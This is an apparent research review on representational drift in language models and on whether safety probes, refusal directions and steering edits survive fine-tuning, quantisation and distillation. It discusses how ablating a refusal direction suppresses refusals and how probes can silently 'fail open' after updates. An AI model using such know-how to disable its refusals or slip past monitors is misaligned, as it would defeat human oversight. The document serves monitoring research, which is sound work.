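One explanation of drift is that training keeps changing the weights after performance levels off. Stochastic gradient descent updates them after every small batch of examples, and each update is partly noise. Later updates correct changes that raise the loss but not changes that leave it the same, so the uncorrected changes add up.

*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) analyses drift in several small networks. The simplest turns an input x of n numbers into a shorter output y = Wx of m numbers. It learns to keep the m directions along which the inputs vary most and to suppress the rest. If W does this, QW does too for any rotation Q, so the solutions form a continuous family.

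Split an input into x∥, the part that the network keeps, and x⊥, the part that it ignores. Once the network has reached a solution, one further example changes the weights by

ΔW = η W x∥ x⊥ᵀ

where η is the learning rate. The change is zero if either part of the input is missing. Most inputs contain both, so each one knocks W slightly off the solution, and the corrections bring it back to a slightly different rotation. If the inputs have a variance of 1 along each direction the network keeps, and a small variance λ along each direction it ignores, the representation drifts at a rate of about

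η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m) / 8

Doubling the learning rate makes the drift eight times as fast. Doubling λ makes it four times as fast, even though the network suppresses that part of the input. Pashakhanloo found that ignored input also drives drift in an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, and in a two-layer network trained on labelled examples.

This is purely relocation, since the output contains the same information along rotated directions. But the formula describes simple networks that have finished learning, and a language model in pretraining is still learning.

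### Three timescales in a code model

In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) looked for drift in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small language model for programming. Wilam used 35 checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, taken between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion tokens into pretraining, while the learning rate was constant. Wilam followed 169 Python constructs, which are pieces of grammar or built-in names, such as the keyword "for" or the function "len".

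For each construct, Wilam generated prompts that use it and prompts in which the same token appears outside its role, for instance in a comment or a string. Wilam then scored each of the model's 147,456 neurons by taking its average activation where the construct is in use, subtracting its average where the token merely appears, and dividing the difference by that neuron's ordinary spread. The 5% of neurons with the highest scores, 7,373 in all, are the construct's carriers.

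The prompts partly determine which neurons make the list. To measure this noise, Wilam generated every set of prompts twice, keeping the same core code but changing its surroundings. At a single checkpoint, the two lists shared 84% of their members, so 16% of the list can change even when the model hasn't. Wilam subtracts this noise from every comparison between checkpoints. If 46% of the carriers have gone by a later checkpoint, 30 percentage points count as change in the model.

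Wilam could measure behaviour for the 16 constructs whose grammar fixes or narrows down the next token. After "for x in y", for example, Python requires a colon. The loss at such a position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token, in nats. It reached its lowest level within the first 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training. Over the remaining 96%, it stayed flat in 20 of 24 series of measurements and rose in the other four. Under the strictest threshold for flatness, 14 of the 24 series counted as rising.

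To measure how much the model depends on a construct's carriers, Wilam removed them and compared the rise in loss with the rise after removing the same number of random neurons. The median difference was 0.06 nats at 4.19 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end of training. An extra 0.40 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about a third. The confidence intervals are wide (0.03 to 0.66 at 84 billion tokens and 0.10 to 0.70 at the end), so the later growth is less certain than the dependence itself.

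The list of carriers never settled for any of the 169 constructs, although Wilam had predicted that it would. Over intervals of 20,000 to 30,000 training steps, turnover beyond the noise fell from 40% after 84 billion tokens to 30% near the end of training, which is still about twice the noise.

To check whether the analysis would have detected settling if it had occurred, Wilam inserted artificial settling into the measured series and ran the same analysis again. It detected an abrupt stop in 99% of cases at every point tried between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. It detected gradual settling up to about 500 billion tokens, but missed it at one trillion and later. The carriers could therefore still be approaching a stable set very slowly.

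An earlier version of the analysis made twelve constructs appear to settle near the end of training. Turnover is measured between one checkpoint and a later one, and near the end the only later checkpoints are close by, so carriers have less time to change. Wilam therefore compares rates only over similar gaps between checkpoints. Comparing model releases at uneven intervals could lead to the same mistake.

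Wilam also removed the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens from the final model. Only 14% of them were still on the final model's list. Removing them raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons did (interval −0.01 to 0.42), so the old carriers may have kept a little of their function or none. Removing the current carriers had a clearly larger effect. Meanwhile, a linear probe on the activations identified the constructs with a median accuracy of 99.8% to 99.9% at the three trained checkpoints where Wilam ran it.

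The information and function associated with each construct are still in the model, but they have moved to other neurons, so labels on individual neurons go out of date. A neuron labelled "for loop" at 84 billion tokens has most likely left the for-loop list by the end of training, and its label is then wrong whether it now tracks something else or nothing in particular. Wilam tested one form of referent change, in which a neuron that leaves one construct's list spreads its response to related constructs, and found no support for it.

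### Why the carriers keep changing

Of 18 million cases of neurons leaving a list between neighbouring checkpoints, 57% ended in a return, compared with 17% for matched neurons that were also off the list at the time. The typical absence lasted 10,000 steps. However, no earlier list ever came back in full. Wilam describes this as a lasting pool of neurons that can carry a construct, with the model using a changing sample of them.

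The weights also kept moving, but within limits. If each training step moved a weight by about η in a random direction, D steps would move it by about η√D. In the one layer that Wilam measured, the weights moved 0.65 of that distance over 20,000 to 30,000 steps early in training, and 0.30 late in training. Successive steps increasingly cancelled out, as if the weights were moving within a shrinking region.

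Free diffusion along directions of equal loss doesn't predict this slowdown, because its speed should stay the same at a constant learning rate. A mathematical model of such diffusion in a two-layer network also predicts that frequent inputs drift more slowly, but Wilam found almost no relation between how common a construct is and how fast its carriers change. Wilam considers another explanation best supported: many sets of neurons can do the same job, and noisy training moves the model among them within bounds that tighten for reasons still unknown. Testing this would require training the same model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. OpenCoder's final phase lowered the learning rate, and change slowed for all 169 constructs, but the mix of training data changed at the same time.

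The study covers one training run of one model. Behaviour stayed the same only at the positions Wilam tested, while the model kept improving on its training data overall. Fine-tuning also takes far fewer steps than training on the trillions of tokens covered here, so these rates of turnover don't directly apply to it.

### Features that settle and neurons that don't

Other studies of pretraining, several of which Wilam reviews, have found that representations become more stable as training continues. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut used crosscoders, feature dictionaries trained on several checkpoints at once, to follow learned features through pretraining. They reported that the features and their causal importance consolidate. Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80% of the neurons that recur across separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small persisted between steps 100,000 and 300,000.

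The findings are compatible because one concerns features and the other concerns individual neurons. A crosscoder gives each feature a separate vector at every checkpoint and treats it as the same feature as long as it responds to the same inputs. If the information moves to other neurons, the vector changes but the feature remains. In a list of the top 5% of neurons, the same change appears as turnover. In Wilam's own results, the constructs stayed readable throughout while the neurons carrying them changed.

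Yao and colleagues studied how Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. Accuracy settled by training step 2,000, but the attention heads involved, which carry information from one token to another, kept changing in every training run. The number of neurons with a measurable effect on the answer fell from 555 to a few dozen, and most of those then stayed in the group. A small set of neurons chosen for its effect on one task can evidently persist in a model where a list of 7,373 responsive neurons keeps changing.

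### From base model to assistant

A company usually starts with a finished base model and trains it further, so it is more practical to ask what this post-training changes. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their supervised fine-tuned versions, which were trained on example answers, and their instruct versions, which had gone through every stage of post-training. Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

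The researchers began with factual knowledge and used activation patching to find where a model processes it. They recorded the model's activations on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They then ran the model on a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced a single activation with the one recorded at the same layer and token for Paris. If the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that activation carried information that the answer depended on. Repeating this for every layer and token showed where the knowledge affected the answer.

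In the Llama family, the maps of base and post-trained models correlated at 0.979 to 0.998, and the main locations stayed in place. Single positions still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Du and colleagues had set the lower half of each map to zero and rounded the rest to steps of 0.1, which hides small differences.

But two models can hold different representations in the same location, so Du and colleagues also patched activations from one model into the other. Activations from the base model almost always restored the answer in the post-trained model, but patching in the other direction often failed. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts usable and also develops new ones.

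This resembles conceptual addition in the slow-switching cases, where a thinker acquires a new concept and keeps the old one. It is neither relocation nor referent change. The difference between the two directions matters for a monitoring tool because the old representation still works when someone inserts it into the new model, but the new model may not produce it in the same form when it processes text by itself.

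Du and colleagues next compared the directions that separate true from false statements, computed as differences between average activations. These truthfulness directions were very similar in the base and post-trained models, and probes based on the base model's direction were about as accurate on the post-trained models as probes based on their own. The base model's direction also worked for steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations. Adding it to a post-trained Llama model's activations, or subtracting it, flipped answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as the model's own direction did. On a scale where 1 is a complete flip, the two differed by at most 0.04.

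The direction had the same effect on the output, which is stronger evidence of an unchanged referent than probe accuracy alone. But it is still unclear what the referent is. The researchers measured the activations at the last token of a prompt that asks for "TRUE" or "FALSE", just before the model answers. When the model answers correctly, a direction that tracks its upcoming answer would look the same as one that tracks truth.

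### Refusal directions

Refusal came out differently. Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, and the resulting direction in the base model had little in common with those in its successors. They then tested each direction by steering. To remove a direction, one replaces every activation h with

h − r̂(r̂ · h)

where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. This should stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction should make it refuse harmless ones. The table gives the share of answers from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B that began with a refusal, on 100 prompts of each kind.

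| Direction used | Harmful prompts, direction removed | Harmless prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| The instruct model's own | 1% | 100% |
| From the fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the instruct model. In the fine-tuned model, adding it produced refusals to 85% of harmless prompts, but removing it made no difference to harmful ones. So the direction transferred partially, and less well with more post-training. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work by Kissane and colleagues in which directions from instruct models did control refusal in base models.

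The two "refusal directions" may have had different referents from the start, in which case refusal did not move from one to the other. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts, and removing its own direction lowered that only to 17%. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in their content as well as in how a model responds to them. In the instruct model, these two differences nearly always go together, so the subtraction picks up both. In the base model, the same subtraction probably picks up mostly the content. Distinguishing this explanation from relocation would require harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses.

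### Directions before and after reinforcement learning

Some training methods rely on a direction in the model's internal representations staying the same during training. DiRL, for example, extracts a direction that separates reasoning from memorisation and uses it as a fixed guide while reinforcement learning changes the model. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tests whether such a direction moves by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained with GRPO on school mathematics problems. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same question.

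Nabi collected 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length, and computed the direction between the two groups at each of the 28 layers in both models. The cosine between the old and new models' directions averaged 0.453, which corresponds to an angle of 63 degrees. Directions from trained probes gave nearly the same average, 0.445. In both models, the best probe still separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.00.

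The average hides large differences between layers. The directions were close in the earliest layers, fell to a cosine of 0.17 (80 degrees) around layer 15, and partly realigned in later layers. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so even the lowest value suggests some continuity. Nabi also compared each prompt's activations in the two models, without using the labels. The distance between them, measured as one minus the cosine, was 0.01 at layer 1 and 0.51 at layer 28. Nabi says that the two measures agree closely, but this is true only in the first half of the network, because towards the end the activations keep moving apart while the directions partly realign.

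Some of the rotation could arise because the task is easy, since many directions can separate two groups that lie far apart. In the original model, the direction between the group averages and the probe's direction had a mean cosine of only 0.85, although both separated the groups perfectly at their best layers. That is far above 0.45, so imprecise estimates can't explain the whole change.

Relocation is the most natural reading, because the distinction remained readable while its direction rotated. However, Nabi didn't score the old direction on the new model, so the study doesn't show how badly a frozen probe would have failed. It also doesn't compare unrelated directions, which would show whether this distinction moved or the entire space rotated. It is also unclear what the direction tracked in either model. A classifier given only the words of the prompts reached 96% accuracy, so "contains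 mathematical vocabulary" fits the data almost as well as "requires reasoning". The direction could have switched from tracking one to tracking the other during training without affecting the AUC. Nabi used a single checkpoint trained by someone else, so the rotation can't be attributed to a particular feature of GRPO.

### An edit that outlasts its effect

A model's internals can also stay the same while its behaviour changes. Du and colleagues studied entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first. Base and post-trained models differ in confidence, but their entropy neurons largely overlapped and had similar properties, so something else must cause the difference.

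*Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* (2026), an ICLR workshop paper, examines a more deliberate change, in which engineers build steering into a model permanently. Removing a direction is a linear operation, so they can apply it once to the weights that write to the residual stream instead of to every activation. The edited weights then write nothing along that direction. The researchers edited five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, either to suppress refusals or to shorten answers. They then trained the models further, using supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, without trying to undo the edit.

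The steered behaviour persisted if the new training data didn't contradict it and weakened if the data did, in some cases reversing substantially. But the edit stayed almost intact in every case, with less than 2% of the original vector recovered in the weights. Because refusal returned without the vector, the researchers infer that training built other pathways around the edit, though this evidence is indirect. If they are right, refusal had come to depend on those pathways while the old direction remained suppressed.

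Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, had traced such a detour in much smaller models. They trained DistilBERT to recognise names in text, then deleted the half of its neurons that responded most strongly to place names. The model's F1 score, which combines missed names and false alarms in one number, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more rounds of training, it recovered to 0.915. The concept had moved to neurons in earlier layers, many of which had responded to related words before. These neurons now responded to a blend of their old concept and the new one.

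The concept of a place name has relocated, and the neurons that took it over have changed referents, because a label written for one of them before the deletion would no longer describe what it responds to. The deletion did far more damage than an ordinary update would. But a developer who has removed refusal or a dangerous concept from a model faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale after every later round of training. Inspecting the weights would show that the edit was still in place even if it had stopped working, which only a new test of the model's behaviour would reveal.

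## Frozen probes and thresholds after an update

An edit can stop working while it remains in the weights, and a direction can rotate and still be useful, so researchers have to run an old tool on the updated model to find out whether it works. They have done this mainly with probes, and their results seem to conflict. Duan found that light fine-tuning spoils many probes, while Tsatsos found that probes keep working after much heavier retraining.

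### The frozen-probe test

In each study, researchers train a probe on the old model's activations and measure how well it separates labelled test prompts. They then freeze the probe, including w, b and any scaling of the activations, and run the same prompts through the updated model. They take the activations at the same layer, compute w · h(x) + b again, and compare the new scores with the old ones.

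Google DeepMind uses such probes to screen requests for misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, and its findings in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* informed them. It is not publicly known whether any company keeps an old probe in place after replacing the model. Shire and Kim say their study assumes this practice.

Most of the studies measure the change in AUC, which has an uneven scale. Let d be the distance between the average scores of the positive and negative examples, divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores within each group. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

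AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. If an update removes a fifth of the separation d, a probe that started at 0.993 falls by only 0.018, while one that started at 0.848 falls by 0.053.

### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan tested two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with probes for personal data, harmful requests, high-stakes situations and what Duan calls refusal-compliance. The refusal-compliance probe separates the unsafe prompts of XSTest, a public test set, from safe prompts that resemble them. Despite its name, it doesn't measure whether the model refuses.

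Each combination of model, property, update, layer and training run of the probe is one cell. With twelve updates, six layers and five training runs for each pairing of model and property, there are 2,880 cells. Duan completed 2,520 of them. The other 360 are missing because three kinds of quantised model were not publicly available for Gemma. Duan decided in advance to count a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a final AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

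| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
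| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The 1,680 fine-tuning cells amount to fewer than 1,680 independent observations. Merging an adapter barely changes what the model computes, and the two LoRA rows fail in almost exactly the same cells. The cells also come from only four kinds of training: LoRA on general instructions, on safety, and on rewriting text to remove personal data, and QLoRA on safety. QLoRA's higher rate of big drops may therefore partly reflect its training data. The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is much better supported. It appears in both models, and at every cutoff Duan tried between 0.03 and 0.07, the rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantisation and above 35% for every LoRA-type update.

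Results varied almost as much across properties as across updates. The last column of the next table gives a rough loss of separation, calculated for this report from Duan's median AUCs with the formula above.

| Property | Median AUC before | Median change | Big drops | Separation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 31% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 12% |
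| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 12% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8% |

The probes that started with the lowest AUC had the greatest number of large drops, as the uneven scale would suggest. If we allow for this, personal data still stands out, but the other three properties look fairly similar.

Duan suggests two reasons for the personal-data probe's decline. The probe has to detect specific values, such as a phone number, in otherwise matching texts, and such small details may lie along directions that fine-tuning easily shifts. Also, two of the seven fine-tuned conditions had trained the model to rewrite text containing personal data. The second reason can't explain everything, because in a smaller follow-up the personal-data probes' AUC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, including safety training. Safety training also left the refusal-compliance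 probe nearly intact, so training on a behaviour doesn't always degrade the related probe.

These probes read the last token of the prompt. In a check of 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for those that read the prompt, so a monitor on the model's responses may need closer attention than one that screens requests.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only what engineers know before they test an update, such as its type, the layer and the probe's starting AUC. On a family of updates left out of the training data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.72, against 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. On a model left out of the training data, the advantage nearly disappeared (0.67 against 0.64). A team could use such a predictor to decide which probes to retest first, but not to decide which ones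 to leave untested.

### Evidence against erasure

In most cases the updated model still contained the information that the old probe had missed. Duan retrained probes in 42 cells and recovered nearly all of the lost AUC, and other researchers got similar results with different models. Tsatsos trained new probes on eight updated models, and each separated safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the original probe had on the base model. When Shire and Kim retrained probes after updates, the AUC rose by a median of 0.002. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes that classified statements as true or false made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3, an open model, than on its base version, however many labelled examples the researchers used.

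For these properties, relocation is therefore much more plausible than erasure, though the new probes may not track exactly what the old ones did.

### Large rotations, small losses

Tsatsos studied heavier updates than Duan did. DeepSeek made its distilled reasoning models by fine-tuning base models on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Tsatsos trained probes on four of those base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and applied them unchanged to the distilled versions and to the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. The probes had to separate the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest from its 250 safe ones, many of which contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

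| Base model | AUC on base model | Distilled: rotation, change in AUC | Instruction-tuned: rotation, change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9°, −0.003 | 33.6°, −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1°, −0.011 | 24.2°, +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2°, +0.003 | 17.4°, +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5°, +0.010 | 17.1°, +0.006 |

The rotation is the angle between the old and new models' safety directions. Each direction runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. On a second set of prompts, from the benchmark OR-Bench, the change in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

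This shows that the losses were small on average, but doesn't prove there were none. The lowest confidence bound for the distilled models is −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the test rounds share most of their training prompts. Some of these models could therefore still have a loss as large as one of Duan's big drops.

A 35-degree angle may affect the probe's score less than its size suggests, because the score depends only on position along w. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers and the probe uses only the first. Before the update, that number averages 2 units higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, with a spread of 1 within each group.

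| Update | Difference between the averages | Spread along w | Rotation | Old probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 1 | 0° | 0.92 |
| Difference added in the second number | (2, 1.4) | 1 | 35° | 0.92 |
| Difference moved to the second number | (1.64, 1.15) | 1 | 35° | 0.88 |
| More noise in the first number | (2, 0) | 2 | 0° | 0.76 |

Adding a difference along the second number rotates the safety direction by 35 degrees but doesn't change the old probe's score, because the probe doesn't use the new information. A rotation of the same size lowers the probe's AUC if it moves part of the original difference away from w, though the largest loss here occurs with no rotation.

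Activations have thousands of dimensions, but across a given set of prompts they barely vary along most directions. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so a probe gives little weight to directions along which its training prompts hardly varied. If an update makes safe and unsafe prompts differ along one of these directions, the safety direction rotates, but the old probe's scores stay almost the same.

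Tsatsos compared the measured losses with those predicted from the angles. If the two groups formed equal, round clouds, a probe at an angle θ to the new safety direction would keep a share cos θ of the separation available in the new model. For the four distilled models, the predicted share is 82% to 86%, but the old probes kept 88% to 98%. This is consistent with a rotation partly into directions that the probe ignores, but the pattern comes from only four models and didn't appear consistently in the instruction-tuned ones.

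Distillation also rotated 38 other directions by similar amounts. Tsatsos built these in the same way, but from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". An alarm based on the angle would therefore go off after every distillation, whether or not the probe still worked.

The type of training also doesn't reliably predict how far a direction will turn. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that safety directions were almost unchanged in models trained only by reinforcement learning, with cosines of at least 0.999. But in a different model, Nabi's reasoning direction turned by 63 degrees after reinforcement learning.

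### The same ranking with a different threshold

After a model update, a probe can rank prompts as well as before and still make many more errors at the same threshold. Tsatsos's probes showed signs of this at their default threshold of zero. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. The AUC for separating these prompts from truly harmful ones hardly changed, which suggests that the scores of both groups rose together.

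Shire and Kim measured such threshold failures. For 16 updates between publicly released models, they set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts in the old model. They tested two of the updates on two data sets, which gave 18 comparisons. They say a probe "fails closed" if it flags at least twice as many harmless prompts after the update, and "fails open" if it flags at most half as many.

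Suppose, for example, that the harmless prompts' scores are normally distributed around 0 and the harmful prompts' scores around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. The update then adds the same amount to every score.

| Added to every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
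| +1.3 | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |
| −1.3 | 0.01% | 5% | 0.92 |

Shire and Kim's worst case, the rise from 1.01% to 15.12% mentioned earlier, looks much like the second row. It occurred when they moved a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruct version, and the share of harmful prompts the probe flagged rose from 40% to 79%. The AUC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 comparisons, all of which would have met Duan's criteria.

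At the 1% threshold, ten of the 18 probes failed closed and one failed open. The one that failed open was on Mistral-7B-Instruct. After the update from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%, although its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A company would probably notice a probe that failed closed, because users would complain about blocked requests. A probe that failed open would raise fewer alarms, which could look like an improvement.

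Eight of the ten probes that failed closed come from the first half of the study, which mostly compared base models with their instruct versions. The other two come from the second half, where eight of the nine updates started from models that were already instruction-tuned. One of those two failed on the ninth update, which started from a base model. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two halves, so the contrast doesn't show that later updates are safer. In the second half, one of the two probes that had failed closed failed open when the researchers read the activations at the last token instead of averaging them over the user's message.

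The number of failures also depends on the target false-alarm rate. With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, five of the 18 probes failed closed and one failed open. Five other probes counted as failing closed at the 1% target, where their false alarms more than doubled, but not at 5%, where their false alarms rose by 56% to 83%.

### Mean and spread

Updates rarely add exactly the same amount to every score. Shire and Kim therefore tested a slightly richer description, in which an update changes only the mean and the spread of the harmless prompts' scores. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, an old score x becomes

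μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁ / σ₀

This is the two-moment model, which estimates the false-positive rate by transforming all the old scores in this way and counting how many reach the threshold. Before scoring any updates in the second half of the study, Shire and Kim registered predictions for 63 combinations of update and layer. The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the observed change in 90% of them, and a version with only the shift in the mean did so in 73%. Many of these rates had barely moved, so they were easy to match. Among the 22 that had moved, the full model succeeded in 77% and the mean-only version in 41%. The model explains a change after the fact, because it takes the new mean and spread from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates.

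For use after an update, Shire and Kim propose a related check that needs no new labels. The company keeps the harmless prompts on which it originally set the threshold, runs them through the updated model and computes the new mean and spread. The estimated change in the false-positive rate is then

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

where each bracket is the share of a normal distribution above the threshold T. If the mean rises from 0 to 1 and the spread from 1 to 1.2, a threshold of 2.33 that used to flag 1% now flags about 13%, so G is about 13. The check raises an alarm when G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

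Across 156 combinations of update and layer in the first half of the study, the check detected 92% of the cases in which the real false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria detected 2%. Counting how many stored prompts now reached the threshold worked about as well as the check, detecting 94% and clearing 89%, without assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. Both methods cover only false alarms, so the company also has to rescore harmful examples to learn whether the probe still catches harmful prompts.

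If the false-positive rate has changed, the company can choose a new threshold using the same stored prompts. In the first half of the study, this brought the rate back to within 2% of its target on average, although the Mistral probe then caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones is a more ambitious repair, but alone it often leaves the threshold wrong.

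Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one model themselves, the base version of Mistral-7B, to see which training data cause the shift. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, the rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it was 1.6 times the target. More training didn't increase the damage in either case, though each result comes from a single training run.

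Safety training, which was the damaging update, moved the average activation of harmless prompts by about 51 units at the layer Shire and Kim chose for the probe. The movement was at an angle of 88 degrees to the probe's direction, w, so it carried the activations about 2 units along w. Training on Alpaca, which did no damage, moved them by 29 units at almost exactly 90 degrees, which is less than 0.1 units along w.

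### Steering a distilled model

Steering with an old direction can fail even where the property remains readable. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the distilled models that Tsatsos tested. Both descend from the same base model. Liu and Sreedhar counted how often each model gave the tempting wrong answer to questions that invite reasoning errors, such as ignoring how common something is.

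In the instruct model, adding a bias direction taken from a linear probe steadily changed the share of tempting wrong answers on the three types of question where the models were most vulnerable. The share rose from 31% to 69% as the researchers varied the strength from +5 to −5. In the distilled model, the same procedure moved the share by at most 5 percentage points at any of four layers, with no consistent trend, even though a linear probe could still detect the bias distinction in the model's activations.

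The later layers may no longer use this direction as they do in the instruct model, which would be a change of content on accounts that define content by use. But the steering could also have been too weak for the distilled model, or a long chain of reasoning could have diluted its effect. Liu and Sreedhar limit their claim to adding a fixed direction at a fixed scale, and they don't rule out that better calibrated steering, or steering at several layers, would work.

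### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Duan and Tsatsos measured ranking, Shire and Kim measured decisions at a threshold, and Liu and Sreedhar measured control over answers. A probe can still rank inputs well after an update but make too many errors at its old threshold, so Tsatsos's result doesn't show that a probe will meet a company's required false-positive rate of 1%.

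Duan and Tsatsos still disagree about ranking. The size of the update doesn't explain why, because Duan's updates were lighter but hurt ranking more. The choice of property explains part of the difference, since Tsatsos trained probes only on XSTest, and Duan's XSTest probes were the most stable of the four kinds. The choice of layer may matter too. Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, picked the layer where probes worked best on the old model, whereas Duan counted every layer tested. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw the AUC fall by as much as 0.11.

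Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. In Shire and Kim's own LoRA experiments, the AUC fell by a median of about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's figure for LoRA. According to Shire and Kim, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports average losses of 0.051 to 0.097 after LoRA training for ordinary probes tested on XSTest, where Duan and Tsatsos had found little damage. The models, training data and amounts of training all differed. Until someone varies these one at a time, a probe's survival in one study is weak evidence that it will survive a different update. Quantisation is the best supported exception, but the evidence covers only ranking, on two models.

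None of these measurements identifies a probe's referent. The AUC, the false-positive rate and the success of a retrained probe all compare scores with labels that people assigned before the update, so they can't distinguish properties that apply to exactly the same test examples. A steering experiment shows whether a direction still affects the answers, but on such a test set a direction for long numbers could have the same effect as one for personal data.

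## Mapping new activations back to old ones

If an update only changes where the model represents a property, the old probe can still work once engineers translate the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates. They can fit this translation without labels. They need both versions' activations on the same texts, but they don't need to know which texts contain personal data.

### Fitting a map

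The engineers run a set of prompts through both versions and record the activations at the same layer. They write the old activations as the rows of a matrix H and the new ones as the rows of a matrix H′, in the same order, so that row 12 of each belongs to the same prompt. They then look for the matrix A that brings H′A as close as possible to H, by minimising

‖H′A − H‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between all the entries. From then on, they multiply each new activation h′ by A and give the result to the old probe, whose weights and threshold stay as they were. It is usual to subtract each model's average activation before fitting and to add the old average back afterwards, which removes any uniform shift.

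With 1,000 prompts and activations of 4,096 numbers, each column of A has 4,096 unknowns and only 1,000 equations, so infinitely many maps can fit perfectly. Ridge regression chooses among them by adding a penalty λ‖A‖² for large entries. The solution is

A = (H′ᵀH′ + λI)⁻¹ H′ᵀH

where I is the identity matrix, and engineers pick λ by checking the fit on held-out prompts. The ridge map assumes that each number in the old activation is roughly a weighted sum of the numbers in the new one. The update may have rotated the space, stretched it or both.

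The orthogonal Procrustes method assumes more. It allows only rotations and reflections, which leave lengths unchanged, so the error becomes

‖H′A − H‖² = ‖H′‖² + ‖H‖² − 2 tr(AᵀH′ᵀH)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Only the last term depends on A. The singular value decomposition splits H′ᵀH into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace is then tr(ΣVᵀAᵀU). Since VᵀAᵀU is also orthogonal, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when VᵀAᵀU is the identity. This gives

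A = UVᵀ

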